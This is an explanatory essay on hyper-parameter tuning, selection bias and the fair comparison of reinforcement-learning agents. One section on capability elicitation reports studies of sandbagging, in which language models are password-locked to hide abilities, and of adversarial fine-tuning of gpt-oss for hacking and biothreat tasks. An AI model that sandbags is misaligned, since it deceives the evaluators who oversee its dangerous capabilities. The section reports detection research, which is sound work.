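| 10 | 156 | 465 | 108 | 100 |

The new runs would average 341 if 37% of them solved the task in 71 steps and the rest never solved it. If a search tries such a setting on only one seed, there is a good chance that the run will succeed and the search will miss the failures.

Using more seeds per trial helped random search but not DEHB, whose settings did worse on new seeds when the search used five or ten seeds. Eimer and colleagues suggest that averaging over many seeds makes the search problem harder. The comparison between the two methods is doubtful, though, because the one-seed scores for random search match those they report elsewhere for tuning only the learning rate, while DEHB's match those for tuning all eleven hyper-parameters.

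The final experiments used harder tasks. Each search had a budget of 16 or 64 runs and evaluated settings on five tuning seeds, and Eimer and colleagues repeated it three times. They tested the chosen settings on ten new seeds. For PPO on the simulated robots, the larger budget gave these average returns:

| Task | Existing setting | DEHB, tuning seeds | DEHB, test seeds | Random search, tuning seeds | Random search, test seeds |
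|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3,448 | 7,170 | 4,696 | 6,344 | 669 |
| Halfcheetah | 6,904 | 8,202 | 8,039 | 7,891 | 950 |
| Humanoid | 3,235 | 4,338 | 5,205 | 2,932 | 325 |

On the tuning seeds, random search looks better than the existing setting on Ant and Halfcheetah. On the test seeds, it is much worse on all three tasks. DEHB beats the existing setting on all three, and on Humanoid it scores higher on the test seeds than on the tuning seeds. Chance variation over five seeds would not usually reduce a score from 7,891 to 950, so something else may also have contributed to the gaps for random search.

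Eimer and colleagues also tuned IDAAC, an algorithm related to PPO, on three video games. They report that automatic search can match or beat the existing hand-tuned settings, which took 810 runs to find, in less than a twelfth as many runs. For DEHB, "match" includes results within a standard deviation. DEHB's average score on the test seeds was higher than the hand-tuned average on Bigfish (9.4 against 6.8), about the same on Climber (3.9 against 4.1) and lower on Plunder (8.7 against 11.8).

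### Why the winning score is too high

Suppose an experimenter tries 50 settings that are all equally good, with a true average score of 60. Each setting gets one run, and scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 5 points. The best of the 50 scores will be about 71 on average, because the largest of 50 draws from a bell curve is typically 2.25 standard deviations above the mean. Because of this selection bias, the winning setting looks about 11 points better than it is, even though it is no better than the others.

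The bias grows slowly with the number of settings and shrinks with the square root of the number of seeds per setting:

| Equally good settings tried | 1 seed each | 5 seeds each | 20 seeds each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.7 points | 3.4 points | 1.7 points |
| 50 | 11.2 points | 5.0 points | 2.5 points |
| 200 | 13.7 points | 6.1 points | 3.1 points |

Settings usually do differ, so part of the winner's lead is real. If the true averages of the 50 settings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15 points, the winner of a one-seed search looks about 36 points better than the average setting, and only 3.6 of those points are luck. If the standard deviation of the true averages is just 5 points, the same as between seeds, the winner looks 16 points better and half of that is luck.

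In *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, scores varied more between settings than between seeds in 92% of the combinations of algorithm and dataset. But among the best quarter of settings, the two kinds of variation were about equal. A search can therefore quickly rule out bad settings but has trouble ranking the good ones. For its own follow-up runs, the study used a setting at the 95th percentile instead of the highest-scoring one.

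### How much harm does it do?

An inflated score is harmless if the search still finds a good setting and nobody reports the inflated number. The search does more harm when it replaces a good setting with a worse one. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, call this overtuning and define it as the gap in true performance between the final choice and the best setting that ranked first at any point in the search. They divide this gap by the largest improvement the search had achieved over the first or default setting. If the error rate is 20% for the default, 15% for a setting that ranked first early in the search and 21% for the final choice, the result is (21 − 15)/(20 − 15) = 1.2. Any value above 1 means that the experimenter would have done better not to search.

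Schneider and colleagues reanalysed data from large tuning studies in supervised learning, leaving out searches that had hardly improved on their starting point. About 60% of the remaining searches had no overtuning, but about 10% ended with a setting worse than the default or the first one tried. Overtuning was less common with more data and with repeated cross-validation, which tests each setting on many different splits of the data. Bayesian optimisation led to overtuning slightly more often than random search, but the loss was smaller when it happened. Makarova's stopping rule reduced the loss only a little.

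Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, argue that tuning on the test set is less dangerous than textbooks suggest. They trained 36,000 image and text models and chose the best of 30 random settings by its score on either separate validation data or the test data. Tuning on the test data inflated the scores of all 40 combinations of model and benchmark, but in 35 of them the average inflation was smaller than the standard deviation between runs. The rankings barely changed when every model was tuned this way, and the top model stayed the same on all five benchmarks. Tuning only one model on the test data made the comparison unfair, and that model moved up the rankings in 18 of the 40 cases.

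Inflation smaller than the noise can still distort a comparison, because averaging over searches reduces noise but not bias. If every search inflates the score by half a standard deviation, the inflation is 2.7 standard errors in an average over 30 searches. The results may also not carry over to reinforcement learning, where scores often vary more between seeds. Eimer and colleagues found far larger gaps.

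### Three remedies

One remedy is to use several seeds per trial, so that a setting has to do well repeatedly to be selected. Eimer and colleagues recommend at least five. *When (and How) to Trust the Expert* used 20 seeds for each of its 30 trials and scored every trial by the interquartile mean. That is 600 training runs per method if no trial stops early.

Repeating only the most promising settings saves computation. An experimenter could try 50 settings once each, then run the best five again with ten new seeds each and choose between them using only the new scores, for a total of 100 runs. If all the settings were equally good, the winner's new score would be about 1.8 points too high on average, compared with 11.2 after the first round. Giving all 50 settings ten seeds would take 500 runs, and the winner's score would still be about 3.6 points too high. Barsce and colleagues saved computation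 in a similar way. The first version of their method spent most of its repeat runs on unpromising settings, so they added a rule for deciding which settings to run more times.

The remaining bias disappears if the experimenter runs the chosen setting on fresh test seeds and reports only those scores. *Reinforcement Learning via Advantage Guidance* (2026) tuned with four seeds and then ran its main experiments with ten new ones. On one benchmark it also tuned on only two of the five tasks in each group and used the chosen setting for all five. *Spectral Prioritized Sweeping in Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ran 200 Optuna trials with seed numbers shifted by 100,000 so that they could not overlap with the evaluation seeds. *When (and How) to Trust the Expert* used 100 fresh seeds for the final scores on three of its tasks and 50 on the fourth.

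Testing the chosen setting on fresh seeds corrects the reported score but does not change which setting was chosen. If the search picked an unreliable setting, the test will show it. If the experimenter then searches again and reuses the same test seeds, those seeds become part of the tuning.

### Tuning networks that predict a changing sequence

In *Gated recurrence enables simple and accurate sequence prediction*, Foucault and Meyniel (2021) trained small neural networks to predict the next item in a sequence of zeros and ones. In the simplest version, the probability of a one had a 1-in-75 chance of jumping to a new random value at each step, and otherwise stayed constant. As in the two-button task, the network had to detect changes without overreacting to random variation. It learned from its prediction errors and received no rewards.

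To find out which mechanisms a network needs for its tasks, Foucault and Meyniel compared a full network with versions that each lacked one mechanism, such as gating, which lets units multiply each other's activity. To make the comparison fair, they tuned the initial learning rate and the size of the random initial weights separately for each version, on every task and at several network sizes. Each search used Bayesian optimisation with a Gaussian process and the upper confidence bound, and ran for 60 iterations with ten seeds per iteration, for a total of 600 trained networks.

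For networks with 11 units in the simplest task, the best learning rate was 0.066 for the full network and 0.017 for the network without gating. Using the same learning rate for both could have made one look worse than it was.

Foucault and Meyniel did not use the search data in any other analysis. They trained 20 networks of each kind with the chosen settings and tested them on new sequences. On a scale where 0% is chance level and 100% is the best possible prediction, the full network reached 99%. The network without gating was about six times as far from the optimum as the full network. Each kind of network had its own search and was scored on new data, so a badly chosen learning rate or selection bias is unlikely to explain the difference.

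The searches may have been less fair to one of the other versions, in which training adjusted only the output connections. In the simplest task, the best learning rate found was exactly 0.1 for networks with 3, 11 and 45 units. This looks like the upper end of the search range, so a higher value might have worked better.

### Tuning an agent that untangles knots

*Computations of the slice genus and the unknotting number of links* describes a search and the checks on it in unusual detail. Its best agent mixes a trained policy with random moves to simplify knots and links in five versions of a mathematical game. Accuracy is the share of knots and links for which the agent matches or improves on the best known result.

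The experimenters first tuned a purely random agent, with 300 iterations of Bayesian optimisation for each version of the game. In four versions, the best value of one hyper-parameter was at the upper limit of its range, so they raised the limit from 10 to 100 and searched again. They ran two independent searches for each version. They then tested the ten best settings from each search five more times on a larger set of links and chose the one with the highest average. In three versions, the settings ranked first in the searches scored up to 3.5 points lower than those chosen after retesting.

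For the mixed agent, the study also checked which hyper-parameters had any visible effect. It repeated evaluations of identical settings and took the median difference between repeats as a noise floor. It then sorted the values of each hyper-parameter into five equal groups and measured the gap in average accuracy between the best and worst group. All figures are in percentage points:

| Version of the game | Noise floor | Effect of the mixing rate | Largest effect of any other hyper-parameter |
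|---|---|---|---|
| Unknotting | 1.1 | 18.3 | 0.7 |
| Ribbon | 1.1 | 9.4 | 0.9 |
| Slice | 1.0 | 10.4 | 2.0 |
| Strong ribbon | 1.2 | 12.6 | 0.8 |
| Strong slice | 0.8 | 6.7 | 0.4 |

Only the mixing rate, which sets how often random moves replace the policy's choices, had a large effect in every version. The one other effect above the noise floor came from a move that exists only in the two slice versions. The noise floor is a strict standard for the remaining hyper-parameters because it is based on differences between single evaluations, while each group average combines dozens. Some of their effects could be real but too small to matter in practice.

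The searches had used a budget of 200 units per link, where a unit is roughly one move, but the final comparison would use 800. High mixing rates lowered accuracy at the smaller budget and raised it at the larger one, so the searches had optimised the most important hyper-parameter for the wrong budget, and running more seeds at 200 units would not have corrected this.

The experimenters went back to a grid search for the last step. At 800 units, they tested 22 combinations of the mixing rate and how quickly random moves fade out during an episode. They reran the two best combinations with fresh seeds, alongside the setting from the Bayesian search, and adopted a new combination only if it beat that setting by more than a standard error. A new combination met this threshold in all five versions, winning by 2.2 to 6.1 points.

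In the final agent, only about the first one or two moves of each episode are random. They add variety, because the trained policy on its own tended to start the same way each time. In the median case, between 43% and 79% of its attempts at a link began with the same sequence of moves.

The study made its final comparison between agents on a test set of links held out from training and tuning. The agents ranked in the same order at 200, 400, 800 and 1,600 units per link.

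## What a low score says about what an agent can learn

Sometimes a search ends without finding any setting that does well. It is tempting to conclude that the method can't learn the task. The argument goes like this:

1. The agent scored near chance.
2. Its setting was about as good as any the method has for this task.
3. Training was long enough.
4. The test measured the ability in question.
5. Therefore the method cannot learn the task.

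If the agent is untuned, nobody has checked whether its setting was a good one. The two-button agent fails only because its learning rate of 0.001 is too low, so raising the rate would help it but more training would not.

A training run that is long enough for one hyper-parameter setting can also be too short for another, because an agent with a low learning rate may need ten times as many steps as one with a higher rate.

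### Four claims about failure

"It doesn't work" can mean four different things, which need different evidence:

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| This run failed | The run's score and the score of a random agent |
| This setting fails | Many runs with different seeds |
| No setting found within this budget works | The ranges searched, the number of trials and seeds, and the length of training |
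| No setting works | An argument from how the method works that holds for any values |

If ten runs with one setting all fail, the 95% interval for that setting's chance of success still extends to 31%. After 30 runs, all failures, it extends to 12%.

A failed hyper-parameter search is weaker evidence that an agent can't learn a task when good settings are rare. If 5% of the settings in a range work, six random trials would miss all of them 74% of the time, and 60 trials would miss them 5% of the time. If a good setting succeeds in only half its runs and each trial is a single run, the search needs about 120 trials to bring the chance of failure down to 5%.

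Failed trials alone can't show that every setting would fail, because a good one may lie outside the range or between the values tried. Sometimes how the method works can show this. Shamash, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Mice identify subgoal locations through an action-driven mapping process*, simulated agents that had to escape to a shelter around an obstacle. In one condition there was no shelter during training, and therefore no reward. Q-learning never reached the shelter in the tests that followed. No learning rate would have helped, because Q-learning's estimates can only spread information about rewards.

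Another failure in the same simulations came from how the agent explored rather than from a limit of its algorithm. The algorithm, called the successor representation, learns which places follow from each action, separately from where the rewards are. When a one-way barrier blocked the direct path to the obstacle's edge during training, the agent failed to escape in 70% of tests. Its training had mixed random moves with rehearsed runs towards the edge and the shelter. When it explored entirely at random, it learned a route around the barrier as quickly as it learned the ordinary route, although random exploration needed far more training.

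Shamash and colleagues did not compare many hyper-parameter values. Different values might have changed the agents' behaviour, so the researchers declined to name any one algorithm as the match for their mice.

### Why one success outweighs many failures

The claim that a method cannot learn a task covers every hyper-parameter setting, so one working setting refutes it, provided the success repeats with new random seeds and the agent has not found a shortcut that avoids the ability being tested.

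Failure is stronger evidence that a method can't learn a task when more settings have been tried. Suppose we initially give a method a 50% chance of being able to learn a task, and expect that if it can, 5% of the settings in our range will work. If six settings drawn at random all fail, our estimate should fall from 50% to 42%. Twenty failures would lower it to 26%, and 60 would lower it to 4%. If we had instead expected half of the settings to work, six failures would lower it to 1.5%. A few failures are therefore much stronger evidence against a method that is usually easy to tune than against a sensitive one.

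### Can anyone test for inability?

When an agent scores low, a defender of the method can always ask for another hyper-parameter search. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, acknowledges the same problem in tests of language models for dangerous abilities. There will always be some way to improve a model's score, and how hard evaluators should try is an open question.

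This is a good objection to the claim that no setting works, but not to the claim that a search with a stated budget found no working setting. Anyone can refute the second claim by finding a working setting in the same ranges with the same budget. The intended use can determine how large the budget should be. For dangerous abilities, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* suggests an effort comparable to a motivated bad actor's.

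A positive control makes a failed hyper-parameter search more informative. The experimenter runs the same search on a case where success is known to be possible. If the search fails there too, its failure on the new task is only weak evidence that the agent can't learn that task.

Testing an agent on an easier version of the task can also help show whether a low score comes from bad tuning. Shamash and colleagues trained each algorithm until the agents from all 100 seeds could find the shelter in the basic arena, then used the same amount of training in the altered arenas. If an agent failed in an altered arena, they already knew its algorithm could learn a route in the basic one. Bad tuning could still explain the failure, because the harder version may need different hyper-parameters.

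### Can A-Learning tell two from one?

In *Discerning Quantity*, Donnelly and Keedwell (2026) tested whether two algorithms could learn to choose the larger of two groups of rewards, an ability called numerosity. They used Animal-AI, a three-dimensional virtual world for experiments modelled on animal psychology. The agent starts on a barrier between two pits, one with a single reward and the other with two, and can enter only one pit per episode. It senses objects and their distances through nine rays. Each reward is worth 2 points, and the agent loses a small number of points at every time step.

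One algorithm was A-Learning, which comes from theories of how animals form associations. An earlier study had used a text simulator, where the agent chose "more" or "less", to predict that A-Learning would learn to prefer larger amounts of food. Donnelly and Keedwell tried six combinations of its learning rate α and a second hyper-parameter β, which controls how much learned values affect the choice of action. They ran each combination ten times, for 1,000 episodes each time, with no earlier training.

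The other algorithm was PPO. Some PPO agents first trained for 10,000 steps, either in a narrow tunnel or in an open field, with five settings for each. An untrained version had only one setting. The table shows the average reward when the right-hand pit held two rewards:

| Agent | Average over settings | Best setting |
|---|---|---|
| A-Learning | 1.95 | 2.32 |
| PPO, trained in the tunnel | 0.52 | 0.88 |
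| PPO, trained in the open field | 0.23 | 1.30 |
| PPO, untrained | −0.87 | one setting only |
| Random movement | 0.46 | no settings |
| Hand-coded agent | 2.93 | no settings |

The hand-coded agent heads for the side where it detects more rewards, and it collected both rewards in every episode. It is a positive control for the senses, because it shows that nine rays provide enough information to collect them.

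Random movement is a poor baseline for numerosity because it often finds no reward. Judging by the hand-coded agent's score, an agent that chose a pit by coin toss, walked straight to it and emptied it would average roughly 2. A-Learning's average of 1.95 is far above random movement but no better than the coin-toss agent's. The share of episodes in which an agent entered the better pit would have been easier to interpret.

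A-Learning's best setting is better evidence of what it can learn than its average over all six settings, which describes how it does with a typical choice. With α = 1 and β = 2, it learned to collect both rewards in eight of ten runs. Donnelly and Keedwell then swapped the pits and ran this setting ten more times. It averaged 2.44, slightly more than the hand-coded agent's 2.34, so its success was not just luck from picking the best of six settings. These were the highest values of α and β tried, so larger ones may work better. Donnelly and Keedwell warn that increasing them further would eventually make learning unstable, but they did not test at what point.

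It is also unclear what β did. Donnelly and Keedwell say a higher β causes more exploration, but under their formula it causes less, because the probability of an action is proportional to e^(βv), where v is the action's learned value. If one of nine actions has a value of 2 and the others 0, the agent picks it 13% of the time with β = 0.1 and 87% of the time with β = 2. If the code follows the formula, some agents with a low β may have scored worse because they made little use of what they had learned.

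### Does the environment explain the failure?

Even the successful runs don't demonstrate numerosity, because the rewards stayed in the same places and an agent could learn a route without comparing quantities. To prevent this, the third experiment put one reward in each pit and another at a random position in every episode. The setting that had done best in the first experiment now did worst. The best setting was now α = 0.1 and β = 0.5, which averaged a reward of 1.39, compared with 1.02 across all six settings and 1.80 for the hand-coded agent. Six settings are a small sample for an algorithm this sensitive. Even if all six had been drawn at random and had failed, up to 46% of the range could still work.

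The second experiment, with two rewards against three, used only the setting that had performed best in the first, so its poor result is evidence about that setting, not about A-Learning in general. Similarly, in a larger version of the third experiment, an agent with 15 rays scored 1.78 and one with nine rays scored 3.20. Donnelly and Keedwell inferred from this that the agents learned movements and did not compare quantities. But they had chosen the setting using an agent with nine rays, and it may not have suited one with 15.

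A-Learning's scores levelled off during the runs, so more episodes with the same settings would probably not have helped. There is less reason to think this about PPO, which other researchers had trained in Animal-AI for 2 million steps, 200 times as long as in this experiment. Donnelly and Keedwell expect that longer training would only have reinforced PPO's first successful behaviour. They note that a PPO agent trained for 70 million steps won an Animal-AI competition but did not reliably pass the numerosity tests. This is evidence that longer training is not enough by itself, but they did not test this in their own experiment.

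PPO's scores also depended on which side an agent learned to favour in training. The best tunnel-trained agent averaged 2.26 when the left pit held two rewards and 0.88 when the right one did. Donnelly and Keedwell appear to have trained only one agent per setting, so a difference between settings may just be due to variation between training runs.

They attribute the failures mainly to the complexity of the environment and to how the agents perceive it. Bad tuning could also be a cause, because moving from the text simulator to Animal-AI changed the task, and the best setting often changes with the task. To separate these explanations, an experimenter could tune A-Learning equally thoroughly in both environments, or start with the rewards close to the agent and gradually move them away.

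Donnelly and Keedwell also make an argument that doesn't depend on tuning. They say A-Learning gives every reward the same weight regardless of location, so it can't value a reward more because another is beside it. If this is right, changing α and β will not help. One could test this by adding the number of rewards in each pit to the agent's input and seeing whether the failures disappear.

They conclude that the agents did not reliably learn numerosity within the experiment's computational budget, which is a suitably limited claim. They also suggest that both algorithms lack fundamental mechanisms for numerosity unless they get more training and support. But too little training and a missing mechanism are different explanations, and the scores are consistent with both.

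### Fine-tuning as a test of ability

Safety evaluators have a similar problem when they test whether a language model could help with something dangerous, such as a cyberattack. A model may score low because it lacks the ability, but it may also be refusing to answer, responding badly to the prompt, or hiding what it can do (sandbagging). Evaluators therefore sometimes train the model further (fine-tuning) and test it again. If the score stays low and the training was suitable, they have better evidence that the model lacks the ability.

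*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) shows how much the choice of training can matter. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. A second team had to find those two. Training on a single correct demonstration of a task restored full performance on it. But the second team ran out of time to set up this training for a set of hacking exercises, the only test on which one of the two models, Oak, underperformed. They trained Oak on two other tasks, saw no improvement in hacking, and wrongly classified it as honest. After the game, training on one hacking demonstration raised Oak's hacking score by about 35 percentage points.

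Training the models to stop refusing requests didn't reveal the hidden abilities either. Taylor and colleagues tried several learning rates and other hyper-parameter values, but performance mostly got worse. The problem was probably the training data, which better tuning could not fix.

A higher score after fine-tuning doesn't prove that the model was hiding anything. The password raised Oak's hacking score by only 13 points, much less than the demonstration did. Honest models sometimes improved by 10 points. Nearly all models learned to win at tic-tac-toe, because the opponent always played the same way and they could copy the winning moves. The searchers also kept whichever stage of training scored highest on the test, which inflates the gains. These problems matter less when assessing what an attacker could do with the model, since an attacker can train it too.

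Models with a known hidden ability can serve as positive controls. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) compares a model's score when the ability is hidden with its score when the ability is available, and tests how much of the gap each method recovers on held-out questions. If a model scores 30% with the ability hidden and 80% with it available, a method that raises the score to 75% has recovered nine tenths of the gap. If a method recovers only a tenth, its failure to raise a new model's score would be weak evidence that the new model lacks the ability.

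Success on such a control may not carry over to a model that underperforms for other reasons. Taylor and colleagues caution that password-locked models may be unusually easy to unlock. A model could also avoid good answers so consistently during reinforcement learning that there are none to reward, much as the puzzle-playing models almost never tried the hammer.

Evaluators can also tune the hyper-parameters of fine-tuning. *TamperBench* (2026) uses Optuna to search for effective training settings before measuring how well a model's safeguards resist tampering.

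### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and retrain, its researchers tried to make it as dangerous as they could. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues assumed an attacker who was an expert in reinforcement learning and could spend millions of dollars on computing, but could not build such a model from scratch (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025).

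On one set of questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned model did better than the human experts. The fine-tuned model still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures, although the researchers had created training data for this.

In cybersecurity, training on 264 hacking challenges barely helped. Scores on the hardest challenges rose slightly, but the gain was within the margin of error. On simulated networks, the model never succeeded without hints. Supervised training and several ways of using extra attempts added at most four points. The model had not refused the tasks before training, so refusals could not explain the low scores. It mostly failed because it managed its time poorly, had trouble with tools and stopped too early.

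Wallace and colleagues consider poor results on these tests a strong sign that a model lacks skills it would need to carry out cyberattacks on its own. They also say their training might not have brought out the model's full ability, for reasons including small datasets and simple tools. The model scored zero on the simulated networks, but OpenAI's stronger o3 model also scored zero without hints, so the test could not measure how far either model was from succeeding.

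METR (2025), an independent evaluation group, reviewed the method before the release and made 17 recommendations. It asked OpenAI to distinguish refusals from lack of ability, to state its assumptions about an attacker's computing power, skills and data, and to train on biology data closer to the test. OpenAI adopted five of the seven recommendations about bringing out the model's abilities. OpenAI did not publish the scores that would count as dangerous, so readers can compare gpt-oss with other models but can't check how close it came to the threshold.

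### How to word a negative result

*Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a claim about a model's abilities applies only to the test configuration unless it includes how the testers tried to bring out those abilities. In its published safety assessment, OpenAI reports separately on gpt-oss as released and after adversarial fine-tuning, so readers can tell which version each verdict covers. OpenAI also mentions that the fine-tuning used its own training methods.

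*A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) guidance for its evaluators, recommends starting with a baseline and a pilot study, fixing obvious failures, and reporting both positive and negative results. It also relates elicitation effort to the skills and resources of different attackers.

A negative result should name the settings, training and test that produced it:

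| Too strong | Supported by the evidence |
|---|---|
| A-Learning cannot learn numerosity | None of six settings reliably chose the larger group when one reward's position varied, in ten runs of 1,000 episodes each |
| PPO cannot learn numerosity | PPO did not reliably choose the larger group after 10,000 steps of training in a tunnel or an open field, with five settings for each |
| Oak has no hidden hacking ability | Training Oak on two other tasks did not improve its hacking score |
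| gpt-oss cannot attack a computer network | After reinforcement learning on 264 hacking challenges, gpt-oss did not succeed on any of five simulated networks without hints |

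## Comparing tuned and untuned agents fairly

One algorithm may beat another because someone tuned it more carefully. In a well-known 2019 example, two research groups compared the same two algorithms on the same Atari games and reached opposite conclusions. Their experiments differed mainly in the values of a few hyper-parameters.

### Two hours of Atari

Kaiser, Babaeizadeh and colleagues (2019), in *Model Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari*, introduced SimPLe, an agent that learns to predict the next screen of a video game and then trains on those predictions. They wanted an agent that learns from little experience, so they limited it to 100,000 actions in each of 26 games, or about two hours of play. They compared it mainly with Rainbow, which normally trains for 50 million actions. Rainbow needed more experience than SimPLe to reach the same score in nearly all the games. It needed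 over twice as much in more than half of them, and over ten times as much in Freeway.

Kaiser and colleagues had spent considerable time tuning Rainbow, but they tuned it to do well after 1 million actions, ten times as many as in the comparison. They did so because researchers had rarely tested such agents after only 100,000.

Later that year, van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides (2019), in *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?*, adapted Rainbow to the short run. Rainbow stores its past experiences and learns from samples of them. The table compares its standard values with the new ones:

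| Hyper-parameter | Standard Rainbow | Retuned Rainbow |
|---|---|---|
| Experiences stored before learning starts | 20,000 | 1,600 |
| Actions between updates | 4 | 1 |
| Steps of real reward in each learning target | 3 | 20 |
| Maximum number of stored experiences | 1 million | no limit |
| Convolutional layers in the network | 3 | 2 |
| Units in the hidden layer | 512 | 256 |
| Learning rate | 0.0000625 | 0.0001 |

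With the standard values, an agent limited to 100,000 actions learns nothing during the first fifth and then makes 20,000 updates, compared with about 98,000 updates with the new values.

The retuned Rainbow matched SimPLe's median score after 70,000 actions and was about 25% ahead after 100,000. Van Hasselt and colleagues say it won 17 of the 26 games, although their per-game scores show 16. Five of the games show how uneven the results were:

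| Game | Random play | SimPLe | Retuned Rainbow | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 0 | 20.3 | 27.9 | 29.6 |
| Frostbite | 65 | 255 | 867 | 4,335 |
| Hero | 1,027 | 1,295 | 6,857 | 30,826 |
| Breakout | 1.7 | 12.7 | 1.9 | 30.5 |
| Pong | −20.7 | 5.2 | −19.3 | 14.6 |

Rainbow now won Freeway, the game that had seemed to show SimPLe's advantage most clearly, but it learned almost nothing in Breakout and Pong.

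Van Hasselt and colleagues also changed some of the hyper-parameters separately. Going back to one update every four actions hurt performance more than shortening the 20-step targets. Rainbow did much worse with 5-step targets than with 20-step ones, but still about as well as SimPLe. Its results with 10-step and 20-step targets did not differ significantly. Quadrupling the batch size did not make up for less frequent updates, even though the agent then learned from the same number of samples.

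Kaiser and colleagues improved SimPLe after their first preprint, which erased the retuned Rainbow's lead. In the final version of their paper, each method wins 13 games, though the abstract still says that SimPLe outperforms the best algorithms of Rainbow's type in most games. *Importance of using appropriate baselines for evaluation of data-efficiency* (2020) retuned Rainbow independently and also found no clear winner. It attributes the improvement in Freeway to more frequent network updates rather than to learning a model of the game.

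Kaiser and colleagues may have used a weak baseline. Another explanation, suggested by Obando-Ceron and colleagues, is that the standard Rainbow was overtuned to its usual long benchmark and the retuned version, DER, to the short one. DER is one of the two agents in their consistency study, where the ranking of hyper-parameter values mostly did not carry over from short training to long. SimPLe was also specialised for short training. Its advantage disappeared with more data, and after 500,000 actions it was level with PPO.

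Both readings are correct, but they count against different claims. The first, that the baseline was weak, counts against the claim that an agent must learn a model of the game to learn quickly, because Rainbow did about as well without one once it was tuned. The second counts against the claim that DER is a better algorithm than Rainbow, because DER is Rainbow with different settings.

### 162,864 tuned policies

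The Atari episode involved two algorithms. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* studied how tuning affected ten, using nearly a million hours of GPU time. The algorithms learned from 114 fixed datasets of recorded behaviour, without trying actions of their own. Half of the datasets came from Atari games and half from continuous-control tasks such as simulated robots and mazes. Five of the algorithms ran on all the datasets, and the other five ran only on the continuous-control ones.

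For each pair of algorithm and dataset, the study ran up to 200 trials, chosen by random search and the tree-structured Parzen estimator. These trials produced 162,864 trained policies, each of which played 100 episodes of the actual task. The experimenters rescaled each policy's average return so that 0 matched random play and 1 matched the average return in the recordings.

The study also ran the original code of several algorithms with the hyper-parameter values their developers had published or recommended. On the 49 datasets that both sets of runs covered, BCQ ranked above IQL with those values but below it after tuning. This was true on both of the study's summary measures, the interquartile mean and the average shortfall from a score of 1. The tuned agents used different code from the untuned ones, so tuning may not explain the whole change.

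Tuning also helped some very simple methods. Behaviour cloning, which copies the recorded actions, often ranked near the bottom in earlier comparisons. After tuning, it was closer to the middle on continuous control. A version that copies only the better recordings came first on Atari.

On continuous control, most of the improvement in the best score came within the first 25 to 50 trials, but the ranking of the algorithms took longer to settle. This can happen when the leading algorithms have similar scores, because a late gain too small to see on the score curve can still swap two of them. On Atari, by contrast, the ranking became fairly stable within 10 to 25 trials, while the best scores kept rising.

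Hyper-parameter settings mattered more than seeds in 92% of cases, as reported earlier, and in 83% when the experimenters left out outlying settings. Among the best quarter of settings, the two mattered about equally. A comparison therefore needs enough trials to find good settings for each algorithm, after which extra seeds are about as important as extra trials.

JumpStart scored each algorithm by the average of its best quarter of settings, which is less sensitive to a single lucky trial than the maximum. To check this scoring method, it also ran one good setting per algorithm and dataset with five seeds. On continuous control, the two methods ordered only about 3% of algorithm pairs differently when ranking by interquartile mean, and about 8% when ranking by shortfall.

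The choice of datasets could also change the winner. When the experimenters picked 10 continuous-control datasets at random, the winner differed from the overall winner about 25% of the time, falling to about 15% with 20 datasets. Among 8,000 random selections, some put ACT first by a clear margin, while others did the same for DT or BCQ, so a favourable choice of tasks can skew even a carefully tuned comparison.

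These results may not carry over to agents that collect their own experience. With a fixed dataset, a bad learning rate can't lead to worse data, and there is no exploration rate to set. The advice to use 25 to 50 trials is also based on comparison with the study's own 200-trial searches, and a longer search might have changed the ranking again.

### What counts as equal tuning?

A comparison between a tuned agent and an untuned one is unfair if it is meant to show which algorithm is better. Researchers can treat both sides equally in several ways, and each suits some algorithms more than others:

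| Rule | Algorithms that benefit |
|---|---|
| Default settings for all | Those with defaults that someone tuned on similar tasks |
| Equal numbers of trials | Those with few important hyper-parameters, well-chosen ranges or expensive trials |
| Equal computation | Those that train quickly |
| One setting for all tasks | Those whose good settings overlap between tasks |
| Budget curves | None through the choice of budget, but search ranges still matter |

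Comparing agents at their default settings takes little compute and shows what a user gets without tuning, but the result partly depends on how well the defaults were chosen. JumpStart measured how much this choice matters. For six algorithms, it pooled the best 10% of trials from each of many environments and made the median value of each numerical hyper-parameter the new default. On 25 held-out environments, the interquartile mean rose from 0.47 with a popular library's defaults to 0.70 with the new ones, while a full search on each environment gave 0.93. Better defaults therefore achieved half of the gain from tuning without any trials on the new environments. Comparing defaults would be fairer if every algorithm's defaults came from the same procedure, applied to tasks outside the comparison.

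Giving each algorithm 50 trials can still be unfair, because the chance that a trial succeeds depends on the search range. Suppose an algorithm works whenever its learning rate is between 0.001 and 0.01. If the search draws learning rates on a logarithmic scale between 0.001 and 0.1, half of all trials succeed, and five trials have a 97% chance of finding a good value. If the range is 0.000001 to 0.1, a fifth of trials succeed, and the chance drops to 67%. A researcher who knows one algorithm well can give it the narrow range without intending to favour it.

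Extra hyper-parameters have a similar effect. If an algorithm has one hyper-parameter and half of its range works, ten random trials almost always find a good setting. If it has four and each must be in the good half of its range, only one setting in 16 works, and ten trials find a good one 48% of the time. Hyper-parameters that hardly affect performance don't make a good setting harder to find by random search.

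In JumpStart, ACT ranked first on continuous control with 190 trials per dataset to tune six hyper-parameters, while VQ-BeT had about 155 to tune twelve. This may have put VQ-BeT at a disadvantage, although three hyper-parameters typically accounted for about three quarters of its measured sensitivity. Wider search ranges would probably not have helped much, because good settings were hardly more likely than others to lie near the edge of a range.

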